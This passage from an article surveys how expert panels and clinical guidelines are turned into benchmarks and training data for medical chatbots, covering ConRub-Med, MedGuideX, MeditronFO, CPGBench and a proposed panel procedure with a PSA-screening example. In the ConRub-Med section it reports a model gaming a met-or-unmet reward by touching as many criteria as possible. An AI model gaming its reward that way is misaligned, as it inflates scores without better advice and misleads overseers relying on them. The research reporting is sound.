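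The K-Bench team keeps the full wording of its rubric secret so that developers can't train their models to pass the test. But this also means that outside psychiatrists can't see the rules and object to them, whereas a guideline panel has to publish its reasoning. Developers who want to train a model on the rubric's standards also have nothing to train it on.

Of these studies, the preventive medicine study follows its chosen method, Delphi, most closely, but it uses the wrong panel. The authors wrote the questions and reference answers themselves, then reviewed them over three rounds until they all agreed. Two investigators scored the chatbots. Anonymous feedback protects people much less when they are co-authors reviewing one another's work, and people who have just written an answer are unlikely to notice what an outsider would dislike about it. Alshahrani and colleagues call their results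 exploratory because there were only 15 questions, but adding more wouldn't solve the problem with the panel.

### From tests to training

All six projects produced tests. They show that experts can define good answers in enough detail to score thousands of replies, and that other experts can often apply those definitions consistently. They don't show whether a model behaves better after training on those definitions.

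*ConRub-Med*, from August 2026, does train a model, but its consensus is among three language models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With up to ten agreed criteria for each of 5,166 prompts, the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in this way:

1. The model writes eight replies to a prompt.
2. A larger model marks every criterion for every reply as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). The average is the reply's reward.
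3. The algorithm makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.
4. If all eight rewards are identical, step 3 has nothing to work with. The larger model then compares the replies in pairs, and a preference counts only if it stays the same when the two replies swap places.

The researchers also trained versions without some of these features. HealthBench-Hard, in the first column of results, is a set of difficult conversations from HealthBench. IFEval tests whether a model follows simple instructions about form.

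| Training | HealthBench-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 87.3 |
| Criteria from a single model (three versions) | 23.6–26.0 | 80.6–82.8 |
| Criteria that three models agreed on | 32.7 | 45.3 |
| The same, with a penalty for wrong statements | 36.4 | 44.4 |
| The same, with comparisons of tied replies | 39.0 | 74.7 |

The second and third rows come closest to a direct test of consensus in training, because those versions used the same prompts, scoring and number of passes through the data. Consensus criteria beat the best single model's criteria by 6.7 points on a test written by physicians. That is encouraging, but each version was trained only once, and the IFEval scores suggest that results can vary a lot between runs. Consensus criteria almost halved the IFEval score, and comparing tied replies then raised it by 30 points, although those comparisons affected only 90 of 15,456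 groups of replies. The comparisons may have caused that rise, but only repeated runs could rule out luck.

Almost all of the medical improvement was on HealthBench-Hard. On the other five medical tests, which mostly ask for a fixed answer, the average rose from 53.9 to 54.3, and the score on PubMedQA, one of the five, fell from 76.4 to 71.8. When the researchers trained the larger Qwen3-32B, its HealthBench-Hard score rose from 9.5 to 33.2, while its average on the other five fell from 59.4 to 58.8. The training seems to have changed how the models answer open questions much more than what they know, as the 40 demonstrations did for Med-PaLM.

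Two medical experts checked the criteria for 17 questions and judged 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, compared with 86–87% of those from a single model. Nearly all the criteria from both sources were medically valid, so consensus had little room to improve validity. *ConRub-Med* acknowledges that requiring unanimity can discard good criteria that only one or two of the models generated. Murphy and colleagues gave a similar warning about strict definitions of agreement in human panels.

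In the same experiment, when the larger model marked criteria only as met or unmet, the trained model earned higher rewards in training but did worse on the medical tests and wrote longer replies. It had probably learned to touch on as many criteria as possible, since a false statement scored no lower than an omission. A panel's yes-or-no checklist can therefore work well as a test but still encourage this behaviour when a model is trained to maximise its score. NOHARM's scale separates harmful advice from omissions, so it would suit training better than ClinConsensus's 30 yes-or-no criteria, which carry no extra penalty for unsafe advice.

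Two of the projects trained models on material from human experts, but neither aimed to improve the model's advice. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on physicians' verdicts so that it could grade replies. Its average macro-F1 against two groups of physicians rose from 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.76 for the much larger GPT-5.1. Wu and colleagues trained a medical model on the specialists' recommendations for NOHARM's 30 public cases to see what cheating would look like. It scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the 70 it had never seen. They designed the training to make the model memorise, so this wasn't a fair test of learning from a panel. None of the projects ran a fair test, which would train one model on a human panel's answers and another on single doctors' answers to the same prompts, then compare them on new cases.

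## What does a model learn from finished guidelines?

Guideline panels have already published answers to tens of thousands of medical questions, so a developer might train a model on those instead of paying for a new panel. Training on the raw documents can make the model less accurate, though. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on raw guideline text, and its average accuracy on four medical tests fell from 53.3% to 48.5%. The model had been trained to continue guideline text, while the tests mostly required it to diagnose patients. Researchers therefore convert the documents into questions and answers first, and the method of conversion largely determines what the model learns.

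### Turning recommendations into programs

Shen and colleagues had more success when they turned each recommendation into a short computer program:

1. They started with 37,970 documents from an earlier project. They kept those from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and dropped incomplete documents and older versions. This left 841.
2. GPT-5.4 picked out recommendations that tie an action to facts about the patient. After filtering there were 3,796.
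3. GPT-5.4 drew each recommendation as a decision tree and checked the result. A converter then turned the valid trees into 2,793 programs, which take a patient's details and return the recommended action.
4. The researchers ran the programs on invented patients, and GPT-5.4 wrote an explanation of each result.

Suppose a guideline contained this invented rule about PSA testing for men whose fathers had prostate cancer:

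| | Father diagnosed before 65 | Father diagnosed at 65 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 40–49 | every two years | no test yet |
| Man aged 50–69 | every year | every two years |

A factual question gives all the details. For example, the man is 52 and his father was 58 at diagnosis, so the answer is a test every year. A counterfactual question leaves out one detail and changes another. Given that the man is 52 and the guideline recommends a yearly test, but not given his father's age at diagnosis, the model must work out what the recommendation would be if the man were 45. It has to infer that the father was diagnosed before 65, keep that fact fixed, and answer "every two years". The programs yielded 4,963 factual and 5,028 counterfactual questions.

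The model first learned to imitate the written explanations. Then, in reinforcement learning, it answered factual questions and earned a point whenever its action matched the program's output. Its average on the four tests rose to 58.9%. A version with 4 billion parameters, trained the same way, scored 55.2%, which was higher than the untrained model more than twice its size.

The programs themselves account for only part of the gain. Shen and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer the same questions directly from the guideline text and trained a second model on those answers. On the two tests they report for this comparison, the second model gained 6.5 and 5.6 points, while the model trained on the programs' answers gained 8.7 and 6.9. Most of the benefit therefore came from practising on well-constructed cases, regardless of how the answers were produced.

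None of the four tests measures whether a model follows guidelines. The training also did little to encourage memorising them, because each question came with the relevant program attached. The model practised applying a rule it was given. A further test is better suited to measuring that skill. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 100 cases from guidelines left out of the training, plus two variants of each, one with a change that should alter the recommendation and one with a change that shouldn't. Given the guideline passage, the untrained model chose the right action in 58.7% of the 300 cases and the trained model in 68.3%. On the variants where the recommendation should change, accuracy rose from 49% to 61%. These gains are useful, but GPT-6.1 Sol also supplied the answer key, and even the trained model got almost a third of the cases wrong with the passage provided.

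Automated conversion also introduces errors that automated checks missed. One guideline calls for collecting a child's urine with a catheter if a clean sample can't be obtained another way. The program for this guideline could recommend both the catheter and another method at once, and correcting this changed the reference answers to four of its six counterfactual questions. The researchers found the error by comparing the program with the guideline. They did this for very few programs, so nobody knows how common such errors are.

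In 1,123 of the 4,623 counterfactual questions with a hidden yes-or-no fact (about a quarter), both "yes" and "no" fit everything the question reveals. The final answer is the same either way, but the explanation that the model imitates still treats one of them as true. The model is therefore learning to infer a fact about the patient that the question leaves open. A doctor would ask about that fact, or would notice that it didn't affect the answer.

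### Writing out the steps of a scoring rule

Some guidelines are close to programs. *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler, 2025) used three sets of rules for intensive care patients. The SOFA score gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, depending on how badly it is failing. Sepsis-3 defines sepsis as a suspected infection with a rise of at least two SOFA points. SAPS-II estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital.

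Because the rules are exact, a template can write out the reasoning for any patient record. It takes the worst value of each measurement over 24 hours, looks up the points and adds them. For example, a lowest platelet count of 90 scores 2 points for blood clotting because it is between 50 and 100. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 15,000 such examples.

| Share of correct results | Llama 8B, fine-tuned | Qwen3.6-27B, given the rules and one example |
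|---|---|---|
| Total SOFA score, current day | 97.9% | 44.1% |
| The same, with exceptions for certain diseases and treatments | 97.9% | 40.7% |
| Total SOFA score, next day | 20.3% | 21.9% |

The first row is unsurprising, since a calculator would get every score right. Staniek and colleagues are more interested in the exceptions. A doctor might correct a model's score because a patient's chronic illness changes what a measurement means. The model would have to learn this exception from such corrections, without seeing it stated as a rule. The fine-tuned model did this almost perfectly, and it also handled unseen diagnosis codes if they belonged to familiar groups. But no real corrections were available, so Staniek and colleagues simulated them, using exceptions that they took from the literature or made up. Real doctors would correct the same score in different ways.

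The last row shows that fine-tuning on the rules hardly helped the model forecast the next day's measurements, which it must do to warn of sepsis early. Even the best version, which had a separate forecasting model attached, caught only 39% of sepsis cases.

Scoring rules are also an unusually easy part of a guideline. SOFA measures how ill a patient is but includes no recommendations for care, so it doesn't require weighing benefits and harms, which is what medicine uses panels for. Staniek and colleagues deliberately left out guidelines that rely on clinical judgement or descriptions of symptoms, and they don't claim that their results apply to such guidelines.

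### Writing questions from the text

The easiest approach to scale is to give a model a guideline and ask for exam questions. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) did this with 14,192 documents. The open model gpt-oss-120b read each document and wrote about ten multiple-choice questions answerable from that document alone. It then answered each question up to eight times, and the researchers discarded the questions for which it never gave the expected answer. The remaining 129,767 questions made up about a quarter of the training data. The rest of the data consisted of ordinary medical questions from public datasets, new questions in the same style, and invented patient cases.

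Many of these documents are guidelines only in a loose sense. Just over half (7,216) are pages from Drugs.com, a website about medicines, and another 1,184 come from the Mayo Clinic's website. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) supplied 1,656 and the World Health Organization 223.

Before the final run, four clinicians with experience ranging from surgery to humanitarian work discussed the draft prompts and sample questions and rewrote the prompts. The draft had told the model to avoid "outdated" treatments, and they narrowed this instruction because an older treatment may be the best one available in a poor hospital. They also removed American phrasing, excluded low-quality sources, and asked for more detail on each patient's circumstances and the course of the disease. This is an efficient use of experts, but they discussed only how to write questions, not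 which recommendations the model should learn.

One clinician audited 60 items from an earlier version of the data and rejected ten (16.7%), six for factual errors and four for unsafe advice. Because the sample was small, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from 9% to 28%. The researchers changed the procedure in response, but no clinician audited the final version. Two language models did, and they flagged factual errors in 13–14% of the guideline questions, compared with 5–7% of the ordinary ones. These figures are rough, because the models had caught only three of the six factual errors the clinician found.

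The filter discarded the 8.2% of guideline questions that gpt-oss-120b couldn't answer. In most of them, the model had chosen the same wrong option every time. Some of these questions were surely faulty, but others may have contained recommendations that differ from what the model had already learned, for example because they are new or specific to one country. The filter can't separate these from faulty questions, so it may have removed the very recommendations that would have added to the model's knowledge.

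To find out which data mattered, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues retrained two sizes of the Apertus model with one part of the data missing each time:

| Part removed | Change in exam average, 8B model | Change in exam average, 70B model | Change in HealthBench score, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | −2.2 | −3.4 | −3.0 |
| New questions in the same style | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
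| Guideline questions | +0.5 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Invented patient cases | −0.4 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Nothing (second run of the full data) | – | −0.7 | +0.2 |

Only removing the ordinary questions clearly hurt performance. Removing the guideline questions changed the larger model's exam average by about as much as it differed between two runs of the same training.

The experiment shows that guideline questions in this form, from these documents, add little to exam scores when a model already has plenty of other medical questions to learn from, but it can't show that guidelines teach a model nothing. Three of the four exams come from the same public datasets as the ordinary questions, so removing the ordinary questions also removed practice for those exams. On MedXpertQA, the one exam from elsewhere, removing the guideline questions lowered the score by 1.4 points for the small model and 1.3 for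 the large one, at least as much as removing the ordinary questions did. That could also be chance, since the second run of the full data differed by 0.9 points. More importantly, the experiment didn't test whether the model gives the advice that the guidelines contain.

### Do models follow guidelines in conversation?

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. Its benchmark, CPGBench, contains 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025. For each recommendation, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a clinician gives that advice to a patient.

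The test then used each conversation in two ways. In the first, the model saw the whole conversation and had to list the recommendations in it and name the guidelines they came from. In the second, the conversation stopped just before the clinician's advice, and the model wrote the next reply. GPT-4o judged whether that reply included the recommendation. The eight models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

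| | Spotted the recommendation | Named the guideline | Gave the recommendation | Gave it, safety-critical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% | 16.7% |

The conversation in the first task already contains the recommendation, so a careful reader with no medical training could spot much of the advice in it. Tan and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the difference between the first and third columns as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them. The second column is a better test of memory, and its results are poor. MeditronFO's method is unlikely to improve them, since its question-writer was prompted to explain each answer "without mentioning the guideline".

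The grading in the third column may be too harsh. A model had only one reply to give a particular piece of advice, so it failed if it sensibly asked a question first. When clinicians and medical students checked a sample of replies, they judged about 44% to be partly in line with the recommendation. GPT-4o could only grade with a yes or no, and it marked more than half of these partial matches as failures.

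A model's replies can also match a guideline it has never read. Tan and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-4o's replies agreed with guidelines published after its release. Some of the recommendations had appeared in earlier versions or older papers. Others required little more than tact, such as gently encouraging a reluctant gambler to seek help. To find out what guideline training adds, developers should therefore test models on recommendations that changed recently, where old knowledge gives the wrong answer.

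### What comes with the guidelines

A model that followed every guideline perfectly would also take on their weaknesses, including any conflicts of interest on the panels. The evidence behind many recommendations is thin even in cardiology, a field with more large trials than most. Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019), in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association and European Society of Cardiology Guidelines*, counted what 6,329 recommendations rested on:

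| Level of evidence | American guidelines | European guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| A: several randomised trials | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| B: one randomised trial, or non-randomised studies | 50.0% | 31.0% |
| C: expert opinion or very limited data | 41.5% | 54.8% |

Some level C advice is so obvious that nobody would run a trial of it. The rest is informed opinion, which careful readers can tell from the letter printed next to the recommendation. Converting a guideline into data tends to drop that letter. GPT-5.4 recorded the grade of evidence for MedGuideX where it found one, but the programs return only an action. CPGBench stores the strength of each recommendation but gives a model equal credit for weak and strong ones. Training or testing a model this way does not reward it for sounding less sure about level C than about level A. This is easy to fix, because the grade is already in the source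 and the wording of the training answer can reflect it.

Recommendations also go out of date. *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues, 2001) examined 17 American guidelines and estimated that half were out of date after 5.8 years. *The validity of recommendations from clinical guidelines* (Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues, 2014) followed individual recommendations in Spain and found that about one in five was out of date after three years. Recommendations based on weaker evidence are less likely to last. *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations* (Mark Neuman and colleagues, 2014) found that, among the strongest cardiology recommendations, about 90% of those backed by several randomised trials survived the next revision,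 compared with 74% of those based on opinion.

MedGuideX's filter kept the newest version of each guideline in the collection, but that version can still be old. The rule that Shen and colleagues chose to illustrate their method dates from 2010, as does the faulty rule about urine samples.

Guidelines that are equally current can contradict each other. In 2017 the American College of Physicians and the American Academy of Family Physicians advised treating people aged 60 and over if their systolic blood pressure stayed at 150 or above. Later that year, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association set a target below 130 for most people over 65. A healthy 70-year-old woman with a pressure of 142 would get drugs under the later guideline but not the earlier one. If both are in the training data, the model's answer may depend on which guideline more of the questions came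 from. MedGuideX's filter could hide such a conflict, because it treats guidelines for the same disease and the same kind of patient as duplicates and keeps only the most recent, even if different organisations wrote them.

Most guidelines cover one disease, but many patients have several. *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases* (Boyd, Darer and colleagues, 2005) applied the relevant guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with five common conditions, including diabetes and osteoporosis. She would have had to take 12 drugs in 19 doses, at five different times of day. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues, 2015) compared 12 NICE guidelines and found 133 potentially serious interactions between drugs recommended for type 2 diabetes and drugs recommended in the other guidelines. Each MedGuideX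 question tests one recommendation, so a model could answer every question correctly and still suggest two drugs that shouldn't be taken together.

Advice written for a rich country can do harm in a poor one. Doctors in well-equipped hospitals routinely give children in shock a rapid infusion of fluid. *Mortality after Fluid Bolus in African Children with Severe Infection* (Maitland, Kiguli and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial of this treatment in hospitals in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda that had no intensive care. Within 48 hours, about 10.5% of the children who received rapid fluids had died, compared with 7.3% of those who did not. The reasons are still disputed. More than half of the children had malaria, and the hospitals could not ventilate a child whose breathing failed.

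Guideline datasets contain little that would correct for this. The World Health Organization and the Red Cross together supplied only 2% of MeditronFO's documents. CPGBench takes its national guidelines from North America, western Europe, Australia and East Asia, and has none from Africa, South Asia or Latin America. A model that scores well on CPGBench may still give poor advice to a nurse in rural Uganda.

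### Updating the rules or looking them up

Guideline writers can keep their advice current with a living guideline, in which a panel monitors new research continuously and revises individual recommendations as soon as the evidence changes. In November 2020, the World Health Organization's living guideline on covid-19 drugs conditionally recommended against remdesivir for all patients in hospital with the disease. In September 2022, after more trial results, it conditionally recommended the drug for patients whose illness was severe but not critical. A model trained only on the 2020 version would still reproduce the recommendation against it.

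Living guidelines therefore help only if developers can update the training data to match, which requires labeling every example with the recommendation and version it came from. Med Evidence Bench already labels its evidence this way. For a dataset like MedGuideX's, with three or four questions per program, a developer could find and rewrite the affected examples in minutes. Retraining takes longer. The 9-billion-parameter version needed about 49 hours on eight graphics cards, which is manageable every few months but not every time a panel changes a sentence. Deleting an old example also doesn't remove what the model learned about the same treatment in pretraining.

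The alternative is to leave guidelines out of training and have the model look them up when it answers. When Shen and colleagues tried this with the untrained 9-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose by only 0.8 points. But they used a simple word-matching search and cut each of the three passages it found to 700 characters, which may well have removed important exceptions. They also tested it mainly on diagnosis, where treatment guidelines are of little use.

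In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a more careful system. A model turned guidelines on headache, back pain and prostate cancer into decision trees. The researchers checked these by hand and found that the model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a diagnosis requires, or mishandled time limits such as "more than six weeks". GPT-4o then worked through the tree for each invented patient, answering one yes-or-no question at a time and recording every step.

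The system never missed a patient who needed a referral, and its F1 scores for that decision ranged from 0.85 to 1.00. But nearly all the test patients needed one, so a program that referred everybody would have done similarly well, scoring about 0.87 for headache, 1.00 for back pain and 0.97 for prostate cancer. The system's F1 scores for choosing the exact course of action were 0.47 for headache, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer. It did best on prostate cancer, where many decisions depend on a laboratory value.

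Following a guideline takes time and skill, even for specialists. In *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), 13 oncologists traced 121 lung cancer patients through the relevant American guideline, spending more than an hour per patient. The researchers couldn't use the treatments patients had actually received as the correct answers, because doctors sometimes depart from guidelines for good reasons, such as a patient's wishes or a drug that isn't available.

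The results so far favour training models to apply guidelines and having them look up the current recommendations. Training made small models better at applying a rule they are given, including its exceptions, and that skill remains useful when a panel revises its recommendations. It makes sense to keep the recommendations in a database, where someone can correct them and the model can cite its source. It is unclear whether the largest current models still need such training, since all of these experiments trained much smaller ones.

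A model that can look up guidelines may find some that disagree. If a healthy man of 60 asks about a PSA test today, a model with a good search tool will find both the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2018 statement and the American Cancer Society's new guideline, which favours the test more strongly. The developer still has to decide whether the model should follow the newer document, prefer the public body, or tell the man that the two disagree.

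## How could a panel produce demonstration data, step by step, and at what cost?

When current guidelines disagree, a developer could ask a panel to decide and turn its decision into training data. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) outline the closest proposal to this in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*. They object that HealthBench risks preserving regional biases and individual doctors' habits because it relies on expert opinion instead of strong clinical evidence. They think the problem is worse in poorer countries, because the benchmark covers few neglected tropical diseases and its criteria may not match local guidelines.

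Under their plan, every scoring criterion would link to a recommendation in a particular version of a guideline, and criteria backed by better evidence would carry more weight. Override rules would change the expected answer when local circumstances require it, perhaps in a hospital without a scanner. Patients' later outcomes would also affect the rewards.

Mutisya and colleagues call this a roadmap and report no test of it. Other projects have used links to guidelines, but only for testing models. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* connects its criteria to exact passages, and *GAPS* (2025) describes software that writes rubrics from guidelines with the help of GRADE. Mutisya (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*, drew test questions from Kenya's national guidelines. The closest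 attempt in training is MedGuideX, which rewarded a model for following recommendations but did not account for the quality of the evidence behind them.

It would be safer to base each criterion's points on the possible harm, and to use the certainty of the evidence to decide how confidently the reply should be worded. If points depended on certainty instead, so that a criterion with high-certainty evidence kept all its points and one with very low certainty kept a quarter, a reply that failed to send a man with crushing chest pain to hospital might lose very little, because no trial has randomly assigned such men to stay at home.

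Feedback from patients' outcomes is even further off. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI should learn from real treatment outcomes, and that only models trained purely on electronic health records currently do so. Those models process sequences of medical events, not language. The benefit of PSA screening takes decades to appear, so a developer would have to wait decades to find out whether a chatbot's advice on screening had helped.

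### A procedure in ten steps

The following procedure combines steps from guideline practice, the RAND/UCLA method and the AI projects that borrowed from them. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Choose the questions.** The developer estimates how often users ask each question, how often the model answers it badly, and how much harm a bad answer could do.
2. **Assemble the evidence.** Two reviewers find recent systematic reviews, rate the certainty with GRADE, and write a short summary that every panellist reads.
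3. **Recruit the panel.** About 12 people join, including general practitioners, specialists, patients and a methodologist. They declare their interests first.
4. **Rate alone.** Each panellist rates what the reply might advise, ask or leave out, from 1 to 9.
5. **Discuss.** A moderator takes the panel through the items on which the ratings differ.
6. **Rate again.** Panellists rate privately and give a written reason for every change.
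7. **Record the decision.** The record includes the recommendation's strength, the certainty of the evidence, the reasons, any dissent, and the facts that would change the advice.
8. **Write demonstrations.** Two writers turn the record into replies for several kinds of user.
9. **Have outsiders check them.** Clinicians and laypeople who weren't on the panel compare the replies with the record.
10. **Date and retire them.** Every example carries the version of the decision behind it, and the developer withdraws it when that decision changes.

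For the first step, the developer can multiply the three estimates. If 100,000 users a month ask about PSA testing, 10% get a misleading reply, and the harm has a weight of 8 (moderate on NOHARM's scale), the question scores 80,000. A question about a dangerous drug combination, asked by 5,000 users a month, with the same error rate and a weight of 24, scores 12,000. Common questions will fill the list unless the developer reserves some places for rare but deadly ones. *Striving for High‐Quality Clinical Guidelines* advises panels to take on only 10 to 15 critical questions and to include front-line clinicians, because academic specialists may overlook what is practical outside large hospitals.

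Chat logs show what users ask, but not what they needed to know and didn't think to ask. *A patient-centered network approach to multidisciplinary-guideline development* (den Breejen, Hilbink and colleagues, 2014) describes how a Dutch project on infertility looked for such gaps. The project first interviewed 12 couples, and 298 patients later proposed recommendations on a wiki. One of the resulting questions was how to inform patients about adoption, which would not come up in a review of fertility drugs.

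The Dutch project also required anyone with a significant conflict of interest to sit out the discussion or vote on the recommendations it affected, though nobody declared one. A panel for a chatbot should also count work for AI companies as a conflict. The developer may benefit from a vague answer that lowers its legal risk, or a reassuring one that keeps users coming back. Its staff can explain to the panel what the model can do, but they shouldn't vote.

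Guideline panels are slow. Ismaila, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Subgroup (PSG) Method*, compared two ways of running them at the American Society of Clinical Oncology. A guideline took 23 months on average when the whole panel worked together, and 13 months when groups of three to six drafted recommendations for the full panel to finalise. Staff chose the method for each guideline, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Even 13 months is too long for a developer that releases a new model every few months, so the second step starts from finished reviews.

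*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a second reader can check material on a large scale. For each of 7,034 medical questions, three physicians chose the better of two replies, and GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric to fit the majority's choice. One physician then suggested corrections and another audited them. If they didn't both approve, the rubric went through another round. About 75% of the rubrics passed in the first round, and the rest by the third.

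The physicians' work took 632.2 hours, or 5.4 minutes per question. If that total includes the votes, each question received five or six physician judgements of less than a minute each. A physician can spot an obvious error in that time but can't look up a source.

Outsiders who check a panel's demonstrations therefore need more time and a more specific task. They could read a reply without seeing the record and write down what they think the panel recommended and how strongly. If most of them write "have the test" when the panel made a conditional recommendation, the reply states the recommendation too strongly. For the remaining checks, yes-or-no questions are better than scales. Google Research found that yes-or-no questions took about half as long to answer and produced higher agreement.

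### A man of 60 asks about the PSA test

Suppose a user in the US writes, "I'm 60. Should I have a PSA test?" A hypothetical panel of 12 rates several statements, including "The reply should urge him to have the test" and "The reply should present the test as a choice that depends on what he wants."

In the first round, ratings of the statement about urging him run from 2 to 9. The discussion reveals that the low raters had assumed a raised PSA would lead straight to a biopsy, while the high raters had assumed an MRI scan first. The panel adds the scan to the scenario and rates again. The median for urging him is now 5, and the median for presenting a choice is 8. The panel then records its decision:

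| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Offer screening as a reasonable choice, give the main benefit and harms in numbers, and leave the decision to him |
| Strength | Conditional |
| Certainty | Moderate that screening finds more cancers; low or moderate that it prevents an important number of deaths, depending on the number that counts as important |
| Reasons | Small benefit, common harms, and men weigh them differently |
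| Dissent | Two panellists would urge him to have the test |
| Facts that would change the advice | Symptoms, close relatives with prostate cancer, being Black, serious illness, earlier PSA results, no access to MRI |
| Sources | European trial at 23 years; American Cancer Society, 2026; US Preventive Services Task Force, 2018 |
| Next review | When the Task Force publishes its update, or after a year |

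From this, a writer could produce the following demonstration:

> At 60, it's reasonable either to have this test or to decide against it. If 1,000 men around your age are regularly invited to screening, about 2 fewer die of prostate cancer over the next 23 years (roughly 14 instead of 16). About 26 more are diagnosed with it, and some of those cancers would never have caused any trouble. Treatment can cause erection problems or, less often, leaking urine. The American Cancer Society recommends a test every two years at your age, while the US Preventive Services Task Force leaves the choice to you and your doctor. Has your father or a brother had prostate cancer? Are you Black, or do you have any symptoms or a serious illness? Any of these could change the advice. If none applies, it may help to think about whether you'd be more bothered by missing a cancer that screening could have caught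 or by having treatment you didn't need.

The numbers and the two organisations' positions come from the record. The second paragraph will go out of date first. A demonstration written the day before the American Cancer Society replaced its 2010 guideline would now be wrong. This is another reason to have the model look up current recommendations and to use demonstrations to teach it how to present them.

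The writers then vary the user:

| | His father had prostate cancer at 58 | A GP asks about a patient of 60 | He also has new back pain and weakness in his legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The panel rates this case separately; the American Cancer Society recommends a yearly test | Same as for the man himself | Get emergency care now |
| Numbers | A higher risk of dying from the disease, so probably a larger benefit | Also the relative effect, confidence interval and certainty | None |
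| Wording | Plain, without alarming him | Technical and brief | Short and direct |
| Questions | Have other relatives had it? | What does the patient want, and how healthy is he? | None before the advice |

If the man whose father had cancer is at twice the average risk, the writer can double the benefit to four deaths prevented per 1,000. The reply should call this an estimate, since no trial has tested it in such men.

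The GP's version might begin, "Over 23 years, invitations to screening cut prostate cancer deaths by 13%, or 2.2 per 1,000 (95% CI 1.0 to 3.4)." It could add that the American Cancer Society counts a PSA of 3.0 ng/mL or more as raised at this age, and that a second test should then determine who needs a biopsy. But the panel can't word it more confidently than the reply to the patient. Both versions report the same effects of screening, make a conditional recommendation, and leave the decision to the patient.

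The man with weak legs typed the same words about the PSA test, but he isn't asking about screening, so the panel's recommendation doesn't apply to him. A model that has learned only to explain the test well could delay care he needs urgently.

### What guidelines leave out

A guideline recommendation covers what a doctor should offer, but not how to reply to a stranger who has typed one line. Kaul and Khurshid compared 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional with guideline text. The text supported 881 of them (78%) and contradicted 28. Another 150 (13%) concerned nonclinical matters such as formatting or asking for context. HealthBench Professional covers conversations with clinicians. The nonclinical share would probably be higher in conversations with patients, who need more explanation and leave out more facts.

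A panel can rate these matters too. For example, it can rate whether the reply should ask the man about his father before giving any advice. He may give up if he has to answer several questions before he learns anything, but if the advice comes first, he may stop reading before he reaches the question that matters most. The demonstration gives a general answer and then asks, which seems the better compromise when nothing suggests an emergency. There is little evidence on this, so the panel should record its certainty as very low. Unlike most medical questions, this one would be cheap to test, because the developer could randomly show men one version or the other and see which group understands the choice better.

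The panel can't hold a separate vote for every kind of conversation. Lyu and colleagues classify medical questions by urgency (three levels), uncertainty (three), the user's expertise (two) and type of task (21), which gives 378 combinations. They worked with physicians to develop 119 "principles" for the 29 individual categories, rather than rules for each combination. Under one principle, when a serious cause can't be ruled out, the model should stay calm, list the next steps in order, and say when and where to get help. Each reply follows all the principles that fit the conversation.

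Follow-up questions need their own test, because a model can write a good first reply and then fail to ask about family history. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment*, adapted a medical school method in which a trained actor plays a patient and gives information only when asked. They had GPT-4 play the patient in 72 cases, with scripted answers for each. The model being tested had up to five exchanges to ask about symptoms, recommend tests and reach a diagnosis. A PSA version could simulate a man whose father had cancer at 58 and who mentions it only if the model asks.

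### Demonstrations, rubrics or a written policy

The panel's decision can reach the model as a demonstration, a rubric or a written policy. The reply to the man of 60 is a demonstration. A rubric based on the same record might give points for stating a benefit of one to three fewer deaths per 1,000 and deduct points for telling him that he must have the test. A written policy could cover other tests as well: "When the panel recommends a screening test conditionally, give the benefit and the main harms out of 1,000, ask for facts that would change the advice, and don't push."

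| | Best for | Main weakness | When the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | tone, order, length | the model may copy details that the panel thought unimportant | rewrite every affected reply |
| Rubrics | facts, omissions, dangerous errors | the model may learn to collect points | edit the affected criteria |
| Written policy | rules that apply to many questions | another model has to interpret it | edit one passage, then generate new examples |

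Lyu and colleagues got disappointing results from training on demonstrations. They had GPT-5.1 write three answers to each of 3,000 HealthBench questions, giving it the rubric and a clinician's ideal answer. They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the 9,000 answers. Its score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but it made no lasting improvement on 2,000 questions it hadn't seen.

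They then trained the same model by reinforcement learning on rubrics for other questions:

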